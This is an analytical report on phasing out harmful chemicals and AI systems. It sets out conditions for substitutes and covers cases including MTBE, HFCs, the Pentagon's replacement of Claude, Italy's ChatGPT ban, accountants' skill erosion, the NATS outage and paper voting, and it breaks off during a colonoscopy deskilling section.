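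A government can ban a non-essential use even if nothing else works as well. Competitive skiers prefer fluorinated wax because it glides better, but skiers managed with ordinary wax before fluorinated wax existed. Phasing out a use like this does not require a substitute, because people can accept the loss.

Much then depends on who decides what society needs. Cousins and colleagues concede that there will be grey zones. Some people see a stain-proof jacket as a luxury and others as a necessity, and some armed forces insist that only PFAS foam can put out very large fuel fires. A use can also change category, because it stops being essential once somebody develops an adequate alternative. *Combined Application of the Essential-Use and Functional Substitution Concepts* (Roy, Cousins and colleagues, 2022) brings the two approaches together.

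The European Commission's *Guiding criteria and principles for the essential use concept in EU legislation* (2024) sets two criteria, closely following the Montreal Protocol's, for essential uses of the most harmful chemicals, such as those that cause cancer. A use is essential only if society needs it for health, safety or its own functioning and there is no acceptable alternative. An alternative may be another substance, material, technology, process or product. It must be safer over its whole life cycle and perform acceptably for society, even if it performs less well than the original. The test applies to the chemical's role in a particular use, so the same chemical might pass where it keeps an aircraft engine safe but fail in the cabin carpet. The Commission also wants most exemptions to have a time limit, and suggests that users could have to submit a plan for ending the use.

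ChemSec, a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, welcomed the wide definition of an alternative. It said the criteria for what society needs were very broad and warned against exempting whole industries, such as health care or defence. It was reassured, though, that the Commission wants each use to be assessed.

These criteria have no legal force until lawmakers put them into a specific law. The European Union's planned restriction on PFAS uses a test that gives more weight to costs. In March 2026, the economic committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) supported exemptions where alternatives are not yet available and a cost-benefit analysis justifies them, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*. ECHA's risk committee wants any exemption to come with extra controls, such as labelling and disposal instructions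 (ECHA slides, 2026). The economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026 (Blue Frog Scientific, *Universal PFAS Restriction*), and Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reported that day that the legislation was due in early 2027.

### Seven conditions

The official tests and the history of earlier phase-outs suggest seven conditions for a substitute.

A substitute must do the job well enough. The Commission judges alternatives by what society can accept and across the whole market. One firm's preference is therefore not decisive, though users often say that only an equally good substitute will do.

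A substitute must also be available in the volume people need. Under REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, courts have held that an alternative does not count if it exists only in a laboratory or in exceptional conditions. Assessors have to consider how much of it producers can make. Alcohol would have failed this test as a replacement for lead in American petrol in 1925, as would compost as a replacement for synthetic fertiliser in Sri Lanka in 2021.

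A substitute must work with existing equipment, or users must be able to convert that equipment, as carmakers did when they found new lubricants for HFC-134a.

A substitute must be affordable for the people who pay for it. A refrigerant that cost ten times as much as the old one added only a few dollars to the cost of a refrigerator, but a modest rise in the price of an inhaler could make it too expensive for a poor patient.

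Firms must be able to make, sell and use the substitute legally. A patent or a technical standard can prevent this. When Cousins and colleagues wrote in 2019, the US military's standard for fire-fighting foam required the foam to contain fluorinated chemicals as well as meet a level of performance, so a fluorine-free foam could not qualify however well it worked.

A substitute must arrive before users run out of the old product, including remaining stocks. Recycling and exemptions can extend the deadline.

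Finally, a substitute must not do comparable harm. Replacing a harmful product with another that proves harmful in a different way is called a regrettable substitution.

A candidate has to meet all seven conditions. Governments can change some of them by taxing the old product, rewriting a standard, opening a patent or allowing more time, but they cannot make a chemical less toxic.

### A safer match that competitors could not use

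In the nineteenth century, matches that lit on any rough surface usually had white phosphorus in their heads. The fumes gave workers in match factories phossy jaw, a disease that destroyed the jawbone. Safety matches with the less toxic red phosphorus had been on sale since the 1850s, but they lit only on a special strip, and many buyers wanted a match they could strike on a wall or a boot. In 1898 two French chemists, Henri Sévène and Émile Cahen, patented a match that used phosphorus sesquisulphide. It lit on any rough surface and did not cause phossy jaw.

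The Diamond Match Company, the largest American producer, acquired the US rights to the new compound. A ban on white phosphorus would have forced its smaller competitors to buy a licence from Diamond or stop selling strike-anywhere matches. Several European governments agreed in 1906 to ban white phosphorus matches, but the United States did not join them. In 1910 the labour reformer John Andrews reported more than 100 cases of the disease among American match workers. Under pressure from reformers and President Taft, Diamond gave up its patent in January 1911 so that anyone could use the compound. Congress doubted that it had the power to ban the matches outright, so in April 1912 it passed a tax of two cents per hundred matches, which was enough to end their sale once it took effect in 1913.

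The safer compound met most of the conditions years before Diamond's competitors could lawfully use it. But the patent explains only part of the delay, because Diamond had the rights and still made white phosphorus matches, which were cheaper. Opening the patent let the smaller firms use the substitute, and the tax gave every firm a reason to do so.

### Substitutes that did other harm

When refiners had to raise the octane of petrol without lead, methyl tert-butyl ether (MTBE) looked like an excellent choice. Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës write in *MTBE in petrol as a substitute for lead* that it was cheap and that refineries could make it themselves. Unlike alcohol, it did not separate from petrol on the way to the filling station, so companies could send the blend through existing pipelines. American use grew much larger after 1990, when Congress required additives containing oxygen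 to make petrol burn more cleanly. By 1995 the United States was making about 8 million tonnes a year.

MTBE dissolves readily in water, travels about as fast as groundwater and breaks down very slowly underground. Water in contact with petrol containing 10% MTBE can take up about 5,000 milligrams per litre. Californian officials found that people could smell MTBE in water at 5 micrograms per litre, so one litre of that water could spoil about a million litres of drinking water.

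Most of the MTBE pollution came from filling-station tanks that leaked or were overfilled. Santa Monica, California, found MTBE in a well in late 1995 and began closing wells the next year. The city lost 71% of its local water supply and had to buy water for $3.5 million a year. In Standish, Maine, petrol from a single car accident contaminated more than 20 wells. A 1998 study put the cost of treating California's water at $340 million to $1,480 million a year, and the value of cleaner air at $78 million at most.

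Scientists had published evidence in the 1950s that microbes are very poor at breaking down ethers, the family that includes MTBE. Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës think competent chemists could have expected MTBE to persist in groundwater, although the first experimental warnings appeared only in 1990. A Danish professor alerted the country's environmental agency that year, but the agency thought leaks from tanks were a minor problem.

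Even so, Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës have no doubt that MTBE was a better option than lead. Much of the American damage was due more to the clean-air rule than to the removal of lead. Petrol made for the most polluted cities contained about 11% MTBE, compared with 2 to 3% in ordinary petrol. By 2006 American refiners had largely replaced MTBE with ethanol, which Midgley had once called the fuel of the future.

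Researchers knew from the start that HFCs would do some harm. Mark McLinden of NIST recalls that his group recognised in 1987 that these refrigerants would warm the climate, but less than CFCs did, and thought this was "low enough". By the Montreal Protocol's current figures, HFC-134a has about 1,430 times the warming effect of the same mass of carbon dioxide over a century, and CFC-12 has 10,900 times. Replacing CFC-12 with HFC-134a therefore removed most of the warming effect per kilogram as well as the damage to ozone. However, the HFC blend that later replaced HCFC-22 in home air conditioners warms the climate slightly more than HCFC-22 does.

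As the world bought more air conditioners, HFCs contributed more to climate change. In October 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase them down. The Kigali Amendment requires developed countries to cut HFCs by 85% from their baseline by 2036, and most developing countries to cut them by 80% by 2045. Researchers at NIST had expected limits on HFCs and had already repeated their 1987 search for refrigerants. This time they started from a database of 60 million chemical structures and ended with 27 fluids, none of which was an ideal replacement on its own for the blend in home air conditioners. Carmakers have adopted a refrigerant called R-1234yf, which has very little effect on the climate. But in the air it turns into trifluoroacetic acid, which is extremely persistent. R-1234yf also falls within the chemical definition of PFAS in the EU's proposed restriction.

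HFC-134a was a good substitute when the goal was to protect the ozone layer, but it became a poor one when governments also wanted to protect the climate. Whether a substitute does "comparable harm" therefore depends partly on which harm the phase-out is meant to stop. The Government of Canada's *Examining opportunities to support the transition to safer chemicals in Canada* recommends that restrictions come with an evaluation of the alternatives. Such an evaluation might have revealed MTBE's persistence. But evaluations take time, and if refiners had waited for a complete one, children would have kept breathing lead.

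### Three candidates for an AI system's work

The seven conditions also apply when a government or firm withdraws an AI system. It can drop the system's function, give it to another AI system or return it to people.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency uses an AI system to decide a million applications for housing benefit each year and has kept 60 caseworkers to hear appeals. A caseworker can decide ten applications a day, or 2,000 in a year of 200 working days, so deciding all the applications would take 500 caseworkers. The agency could also stop checking whether applicants qualify and pay everyone who applies.

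| Condition | Drop the function | Use another AI system | Return it to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the job well enough | Tenants get help, but so do people who do not qualify | Probably, if it passes tests on past applications | Yes, if the caseworkers still have the skill |
| Needed volume | Yes | Yes, with enough computing power | At first only 120,000 applications a year, or 12% |
| Installed base | Can keep the existing payment system | Needs new connections to the agency's records | Needs files and software that people can work with |
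| Bearable cost | Depends on how many people apply wrongly | Probably close to the present cost | £20 million a year, if each caseworker costs £40,000 |
| Lawful | Only if parliament changes the benefit rules | Only if the phase-out does not cover it | Usually |
| In time | As soon as the rules change | Perhaps weeks or months | Perhaps a year or more, to recruit and train |
| No comparable harm | Wasted money and an invitation to fraud | May share the old system's faults | Human error and bias, and long queues at first |

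Another AI system does best on volume, cost and speed, but whether it is a substitute depends on why the agency is withdrawing the old one. If the old system wrongly rejected disabled applicants, a replacement that handled their cases correctly would solve the problem. The agency would have to check that the replacement didn't have the same fault, because two systems built on the same underlying model could share it, much as BPS may share BPA's hormonal effects. If the agency was worried about depending on one supplier, it would need a system from another company.

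The purpose might instead be to restore human control. Parliament could want an official to understand each refusal, answer for it and be able to decide otherwise. Another AI system would then fail as a substitute, however accurate it was, because officials would still lack that control. It would also not address the concern of Kulveit and colleagues that people lose influence as AI takes over their roles.

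Returning the work to people could fail this purpose too. The agency might let a new AI system draft every decision and have its 60 caseworkers approve them. Each caseworker would have to approve about 83 a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than six minutes for each application, compared with 48 minutes when they decided ten a day. The caseworkers would be formally responsible for the decisions but would rarely have time to find a reason to disagree with a draft.

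Dropping the function would end the AI system's control over applicants whatever the purpose was, but it would also end the checks. Losing a trivial function, such as writing slogans for a staff newsletter, might do little harm. For housing benefit, parliament would have to decide whether it could accept paying people who do not qualify. If a phase-out law names a system but does not state its purpose, officials have to guess which of these outcomes would count as success.

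### Work that people never did at this volume

The benefits agency could at least hire caseworkers to do a job that people have done before. Some AI systems work on a scale people never attempted, so there is no earlier human practice to restore.

A payments company might use an AI system to check 50 million card payments a day for fraud. A person who spent one minute on each payment could check 480 in an eight-hour shift, so the company would need more than 100,000 people working every day to replace the system, and shoppers would have to wait at the till for an answer. Before automation, its staff might have checked only unusually large payments and those that customers reported. The company could go back to doing that, but it would replace only part of what the AI system does.

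The company could also look for another way to provide the same service, which is protecting customers from losing money. It could refund victims, delay large transfers, lower spending limits or use fixed rules that its staff write and can explain. Each of these not-in-kind substitutes would let more fraud through, slow down honest customers or cost the company money. A thousand people checking a random 1% of payments could still learn roughly how common fraud was, but they would stop very little of it.

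## What has taken over when an AI or automated system was withdrawn?

Governments and companies have taken several AI and automated systems out of service, for reasons including a contract dispute and a fear of rigged elections. Another AI system took over in some cases and people did in others, though some of those people no longer knew how to do the work and others could not do it fast enough. Most of these withdrawals were not planned phase-outs, and some lasted only hours or weeks, but they show what happens to the work when a system is removed.

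### The Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI

Claude is a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, made by the American company Anthropic. It was the first such model on the US military's classified networks. Staff used it to search large data sets and write software. It also ran inside Maven, a Palantir platform that supports intelligence analysis and weapons targeting.

In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow the use of Claude for "all lawful purposes". The company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, and he made this formal in early March. President Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude, as Fortune (2026) reported.

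Few people close to the work thought six months was enough. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to start the transition, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A replacement also needed security certification before it could run on classified or military networks. Joe Saunders, who heads a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. By that estimate, some replacements would not have been ready until 2027.

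The Reuters report carried by Air Force Times describes what users stood to lose. Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Anthropic's coding tool and would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers would lose the agents (AI programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves) they had made to sift through data. Some staff delayed the switch because they were still building workflows with Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping the two sides would settle. An official said staff now did some of Claude's former tasks, such as querying large datasets, by hand in Excel.

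The manual work seems to have been a stopgap. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the change, told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes his claim that the Maven work had moved "months ago". A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), which made it less likely that agencies slow to switch would benefit from waiting.

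On 5 October, about five weeks after the end-of-August deadline, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (published in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, BBC News Mundo, 2026). Several of the BBC's sources disagreed with Michael about the timing and said the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran, according to a summary of the report in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026). Both accounts could be true if that work belonged to the last 10%. But Michael was defending a Pentagon decision, the BBC's sources were anonymous, and "about 90%" was a spoken estimate with no explanation of what it counted.

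Even on the later date, the Pentagon finished in about seven months, less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had forecast for certification alone. One likely reason is that the government both ordered the removal and ran the certification, so it could certify the new models first. Saunders also sold security services to the government and may have had the slowest cases in mind. Estimates from people who have to make a change are a poor guide to how long they will take under a firm order, as with the CFC producers who wanted 20 to 30 years.

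Nobody has published a measurement of what the military lost. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. But a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their inbox. That platform was also separate from the classified systems on which Claude had run. The comparison therefore reflects how well an AI system fits in with a person's other tools more than which company made it.

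A former defence official similarly told the BBC that such systems are not "plug-and-play" and that removing one is painful. Other language models were on sale when Hegseth gave the order, but none could replace Claude directly, so engineers had to rebuild what they had attached to it.

The Pentagon objected to one supplier's conditions, not to the use of AI, so another company's model served its purpose and it never tried to give Claude's work back to people for good. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, and the department now uses several. This should make it easier to withdraw any one model, but AI as a whole may become harder to withdraw because more of the department's work will depend on some model always being available.

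### Italian programmers lost ChatGPT for four weeks

When Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023, users had to find their own replacement, whereas the Pentagon could order one for its staff. The authority objected to how OpenAI collected personal data to train the system. It lifted the block near the end of the month, after OpenAI had responded to its concerns.

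A sudden ban makes it easier for researchers to isolate a tool's effect. People who choose to use a tool may differ from those who don't, for example in enthusiasm or skill, and those differences can be mistaken for the effect of the tool. The ban hit everyone in Italy at once, whatever their skill. Two teams used it to study programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and collaborate on code, and where every public change is recorded with the time it was made. Both compared Italians with programmers in nearby countries without a ban, using the difference-in-differences method that Dugoua applied to CFC patents.

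Two studies of programmers who lost access to ChatGPT reached opposite conclusions about beginners. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) found that less experienced programmers did more and better work without it. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found that programmers as a whole did less without it, and that ChatGPT had helped novices' productivity most.

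| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers studied | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after it began | Eight weeks before, the four weeks of the ban, and four weeks after |
| Main measure of output | Whether a person did any productive work on GitHub that day | A combined measure of new projects, changes to code and requests to merge changes |
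| Overall result | No clear change | Productivity down 6.4% |
| Result for the less experienced | About 10% more likely to show output in the first two working days, with a smaller effect after that | The largest effect on productivity |

The length of the period probably matters most. In four days, a programmer can finish work already under way or put off the parts that seem to need ChatGPT. Over four weeks, the programmer has to do the postponed parts and start new projects without it. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the gain was already shrinking by the third day, so their result does not show that beginners would have stayed ahead for the rest of the month.

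The same behaviour could also raise one measure and lower the other. In an invented example, a beginner normally works on two days out of four and makes five changes to the code each day, or ten in all. Without ChatGPT, the same person works on three days but makes only two changes a day, or six in all. A measure of whether the person was active each day would rise by half, while a count of changes would fall by 40%. Kreitmeir and Raschky had good reason to choose the yes-or-no measure, because most people do nothing on GitHub on most days, but it cannot show how much somebody did.

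Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute the gain to the poor quality of ChatGPT's answers at the time. They cite a test in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly, and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. A beginner might well have got more done for a few days without bad code to debug. Experienced programmers, however, closed fewer of the simple problems that users had reported, which suggests that ChatGPT had been saving them time on routine work.

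The longer study is the better guide for somebody planning a phase-out, but 6.4% is probably less than regular ChatGPT users lost, because the figure is an average that includes people who had never used it. If a third of the Italians had been using it and the others were unaffected, the loss among users would have been about 19%. Some people also got round the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky saw tentative signs that more Italians were using virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and GitHub's AI coding assistant remained legal throughout. Bonabi and colleagues tested for both and concluded that neither had much effect on their results.

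They also found that Italian programmers' use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4% during the ban. When ChatGPT came back, the reviews, discussions and problem reports through which programmers help each other rose by 9.6%. Removing ChatGPT seems to have slowed learning, whereas people who worry about skill decay usually expect AI systems to weaken learning. However, the GitHub records don't show whether programmers who tried a new language with ChatGPT's help could also write in it alone.

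The timing made the ban fairly mild. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only four months earlier, so nearly everyone who used it for programming had recently worked without it. The system was also much weaker than 2026 systems, which can finish whole projects.

### Four days without language models

Three years later, researchers in South Korea asked heavy users to give up all language models for four working days. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws on the diaries of ten people, who wrote an entry whenever they felt the urge to use a model, and on later interviews with them. Six were students. The others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher.

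The participants took back some of the work and did it more slowly. They returned to ordinary web searches and found it tiring to think up keywords. The English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime because finding materials took so long. Several participants had not realised how much time they had been saving by using the models.

Some of the work went to other people. Participants were reluctant to ask them for help because they expected to be a burden, but a couple who did ask found the help better than a model's.

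Some of the work did not get done, or was done less well. One graduate student stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Another participant gave up organising information, and others put tasks off until the study was over. In the terms of the previous section, they dropped the function for a few days, which was easy because they knew they would have the models back on the fifth day. In a permanent withdrawal, the postponed work would have piled up, and the participants would have had to learn to do it or find somebody who could.

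The junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". One student had no earlier skill to go back to. She said she would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and doubted that she could.

Participants also benefited. They felt the work was more their own, and they understood it better because they had followed each step of the reasoning. Some learned which parts of their job they cared about doing themselves.

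Oh and colleagues studied only ten volunteers, chosen for their high scores on a questionnaire about dependence on language models, so the study cannot show how common the disruption is. They caution against reading it as lost skill and think it mostly shows that people had arranged their work around instant help. The difference matters for a phase-out because people can rearrange their schedules in a few weeks, while a lost skill may take much longer to rebuild.

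### The accountants who had forgotten how

In November 2016, some of the accountants at a Finnish firm were struggling with a task that a program had done for them until the year before. The firm had nearly 1,000 employees and kept the books of other companies. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues learned of the problem when they went there to ask about automation in general. They first described the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), and gave a fuller account, with further interviews, in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). They changed all the names.

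The task was to account for fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars, which lose value over time. A company records that loss as depreciation, and Finnish rules let it use one figure in its accounts and another in its tax return. Suppose a machine costs €100,000. In its accounts, the company might write off €10,000 a year for ten years. In its tax return, it might write off a quarter of the remaining value each year, which is €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second. After two years it has deducted €43,750 for tax but only €20,000 in its accounts. An accountant has to record the €23,750 difference and keep adjusting it until the machine is fully written off. A large client may own hundreds of such assets, and a mistake in one year carries over into the next. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mostly by doing it.

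In 2008 the firm bought a program made for this purpose. Accountants typed in the price of each asset and a method of depreciation, and the program did the rest, down to a report laid out like the tax office's own form. Its maker updated it whenever the law changed. (The 2018 paper says the firm used the program for more than a decade, but the fuller account of 2023 gives seven years.)

#### How the loss stayed hidden

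The program made so few mistakes that nobody had a reason to check it. Before 2008 the tax office often wrote to the firm about errors and unclear entries, but these letters then almost stopped. When one did arrive, the program had usually already printed an answer, which an accountant called Mary in the study simply copied into her reply.

The firm had all the usual safeguards. The program could explain each calculation, but the accountants rarely opened the explanations because they saw no practical use for them. The firm appointed one expert user, who took outside courses and taught the others. Amy, another accountant, often stopped listening in these sessions because the program would apply the new rules whether she understood them or not. Managers encouraged the other accountants to take outside training but did not require it, and never tested the accountants' knowledge. Throughout,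 the accountants remained legally responsible for the reports they sent.

Sue, who had 15 years at the firm, was losing her skills through forgetting. Amy and Mary had arrived at about the same time as the program and never learned the harder parts of the task. All three produced correct reports, so nobody could tell the difference from the outside.

#### What broke

In 2015 the firm's managers decided to run all its accounting on one central system and dropped the specialised program. The new system had no equivalent, so the accountants had to calculate depreciation in Excel. The managers did not realise how much the old program had been doing, and the accountants could not tell them because they did not fully know either. One feature that the managers left out as a luxury turned out to allocate the differences between the accounts and the tax figures. The expert user disliked the decision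 and soon left, and the firm lost much of its remaining knowledge.

Nothing seemed wrong until months later, when clients and the tax office began to ask why the figures in the balance sheets did not match. The old program had allocated the differences automatically. The accountants had not known that this was part of the job, so nobody had been doing it. By the time they found out, two years of allocations were missing. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures again. The accountants could not correct the records themselves, so the firm hired consultants from the old program's maker, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports. One accountant thought the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

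This kind of failure is more dangerous than one that people notice at once. An accountant can look up a step she knows she has forgotten, but the accountants at this firm did not know the step existed, so for months they believed the manual work was going well. A week-long trial of doing the task by hand might also have missed the problem, unless somebody who knew the whole procedure had checked the results.

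#### How the staff recovered

The accountants asked for the automation back. The managers refused to restore it in full because they thought the accountants should have the knowledge themselves. The head of the department, who knew the subject well, had been surprised when an accountant said that the numbers in a tax report came from the program's report.

So the staff learned the task again, or in some cases for the first time. They could still open old client records in the program, and compared these with their own calculations to work out what it had done. They copied its tax forms into Excel and reconstructed the logic behind them. They read the program's manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments, and solved difficult cases together. The firm ran workshops and made courses at the chamber of commerce compulsory. The staff also wrote their own manuals, so that the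 firm would not lose the knowledge again when one person left.

By the middle of 2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. Mary said she no longer had to look everything up. But Sue, who had mainly done ordinary bookkeeping, now spent most of her time on fixed assets and was unhappy about it. The accountants' team leader called the period "excruciating", though he also thought the return to basics had made the team more competent. The firm later tried to automate the repetitive parts again in its new system, taking more care to preserve the accountants' knowledge.

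The evidence comes from interviews at a single firm. Only three of the people interviewed for the 2018 paper had used both systems, and nobody tested their skills before, during or after. The account is convincing about what went wrong, because the missing allocations were documented. It is weaker on how much skill each person lost, which researchers have measured better in other professions.

The accountants also still had the old program on their computers, and its maker was still in business and willing to help. A legal phase-out might take away both advantages. If a government banned a system everywhere, its records might become inaccessible and its engineers might move on to other work, as the engineers of the Soviet Ural computer did. A phase-out law could reduce this risk by requiring the owner to keep the old system's records and documentation readable for some years. The accountants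 also had time, because a tax report can be corrected a year late, though this costs some money and causes some embarrassment.

### When people know the work but cannot keep up

Air traffic control has less time to switch to a substitute. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday in the United Kingdom and one of the busiest travel days of the year, the system that NATS used to process flight plans shut itself down. NATS is the company that manages most British airspace. The system worked out which part of each airline's planned route crossed the United Kingdom and passed the details to controllers.

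That morning it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included two navigation points, one in North Dakota and one in Normandy, that shared the same three-letter code. The software mistook one for the other, could not identify the British part of the route, and stopped to avoid giving controllers false information. A backup running the same software took over, read the same plan, and stopped as well. All this took less than a minute. An independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates British aviation, published its final report on the failure in November 2024.

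Controllers could still see and direct the aircraft, and the system had already stored about four hours of flight data. After that, staff had to type in flight plans by hand. They knew how, but they could enter only about 60 an hour, while the automated system could process several hundred. Working around the clock, they could handle 1,440 flights a day, but British airspace has more than 6,000 on a busy summer day.

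NATS therefore had to limit the number of flights. Its engineers restored the system after about six hours, but by then aircraft and crews were in the wrong places, and the disruption lasted for days. The review found that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. It also found that the on-call engineer was at home and, when remote repairs failed, took an hour and a half to reach the site.

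As a human fallback, manual entry kept some aircraft flying safely, but it could not handle enough flights to replace the automated system. More training would have helped little, because the staff knew what to do but there were too few of them. To match average demand on a busy day, about 250 flights an hour, NATS would have needed roughly four times as much capacity for manual entry, and more at peak times. It might have to pay the extra staff for years without needing them.

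An outage is a harsher test than a planned phase-out, which would give NATS time to hire people, redesign the forms or reduce the number of flights in advance. But the failure shows that a manual procedure can't be relied on as a substitute until somebody checks whether it is fast enough for the amount of work. It also shows that a backup identical to the original can fail in the same way.

### Countries that went back to paper votes

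In elections, people have taken work back from machines and continued to do it themselves. By 2006 about nine in ten Dutch voters used electronic voting machines, most of them made by the Dutch company Nedap. That October, campaigners showed on television that they could open a machine and, within minutes, replace its chips with ones that could make it miscount votes. They also showed that someone nearby with a radio receiver might learn how a person had voted. The government withdrew its approval of the machines in 2007 and decided in May 2008 to return to paper ballots and red pencils, and the Netherlands has voted on paper ever since.

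Germany stopped using voting machines because its Federal Constitutional Court ruled in March 2009 that their use in the 2005 national election had been unconstitutional. About 2 million voters had used Nedap machines in that election. The court held that ordinary citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge. It did not require proof of tampering, and it let the election result stand.

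Ireland bought about 7,500 voting machines, at a total cost of more than €50 million, but tried them in only a few constituencies in 2002. An official commission declined to recommend them for the 2004 elections because it could not be satisfied that they would keep votes secret and count them accurately. The government gave up the plan in 2009 and sold the machines for scrap in 2012, for about €70,000.

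Returning to hand counting was easier in Ireland and Germany than it may look, because both had plenty of people who knew the procedure. Most of each country had never stopped counting by hand, and in Germany the machines had served only about one voter in 25. The Netherlands is the better test, because many Dutch polling stations had not counted paper ballots for years.

Hand counting was still feasible in the Netherlands because the skill is simple and the work is easy to divide. People can learn in an evening to sort ballots by party and count the piles. Every polling station has its own staff, so a larger electorate brings more counters. In the 2010 election, about 9.4 million people voted at somewhere between 9,000 and 10,000 polling stations, or roughly a thousand at each. If it takes 30 seconds to unfold, sort and count one ballot, a thousand ballots take a little over eight hours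 of work, which five people can finish in less than two. In practice it takes longer, because Dutch ballots are very large and counters have to check their totals.

The machines had not increased the amount of work, either. A country has about as many votes to count after it automates as before, whereas the number of fraud checks on card payments grows with automation. A delay in counting votes is also tolerable. In Ireland, where voters rank the candidates and counters transfer votes between them over several rounds, a hand count can take days, and the country waits for the result.

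People counting by hand make mistakes and take longer than machines to produce results. Governments accepted this because they wanted a count that voters could watch and understand. A faster or more secure machine would not have provided that unless it also produced a paper record that people could check.

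## How much skill do people lose to automation, and can they regain it?

Dutch polling stations could go back to counting votes by hand because a new counter can learn the job in an evening. Most work that people hand to AI systems takes much longer to learn. Whether people can take that work back depends on how much skill they keep while AI does it and how quickly they can relearn the rest.

Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Somebody who starts work after the machine arrives may never acquire the ability, which medical educators call never-skilling. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) also describes mis-skilling, in which a trainee learns something wrong but appears to have learned it properly. An organisation can lose a skill too, when the people who could teach it retire and the documents don't record everything they knew.

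Staff turnover gradually replaces people whose skills have faded with people who never learned them. Suppose a firm starts using a program for a task that all 100 of its accountants can do by hand. Each year 5% of the staff leave, and their replacements never learn to do the task by hand. After ten years, 40 of the 100 have never done it by hand, and after 20 years, 64 have not. If the firm drops the program after two years, it mainly has to refresh old skills, but after 20 years it has to train most of its staff from the beginning.

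### Doctors who worked without AI on some days

The most direct evidence of trained people losing skill to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

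Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. The clinics switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

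Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. The doctors did about four-fifths as many unaided examinations as before. The real number was probably higher, because the study left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the AI arrived. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget a fifth of a skill in three months while still using it every week. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it. If so, the problem was attention, which doctors could probably regain much faster than a forgotten skill.

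Detection may also have fallen because doctors were busier and looked less carefully. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for how long each doctor spent looking because they had no data on it.

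Two of the study's less prominent results strengthen this doubt. With the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' unaided rate a few months earlier. Randomised trials usually find that AI raises detection, so a general change in the patients or the pace of work would explain this result well. The fall in unaided detection was also concentrated in a few doctors. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The women account for about two-thirds of the overall fall, and a group with an unusually high rate in one period often has a more ordinary one in the next.

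A Norwegian trial came closer to the conditions of a phase-out, because the doctors gave up the AI completely. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

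| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
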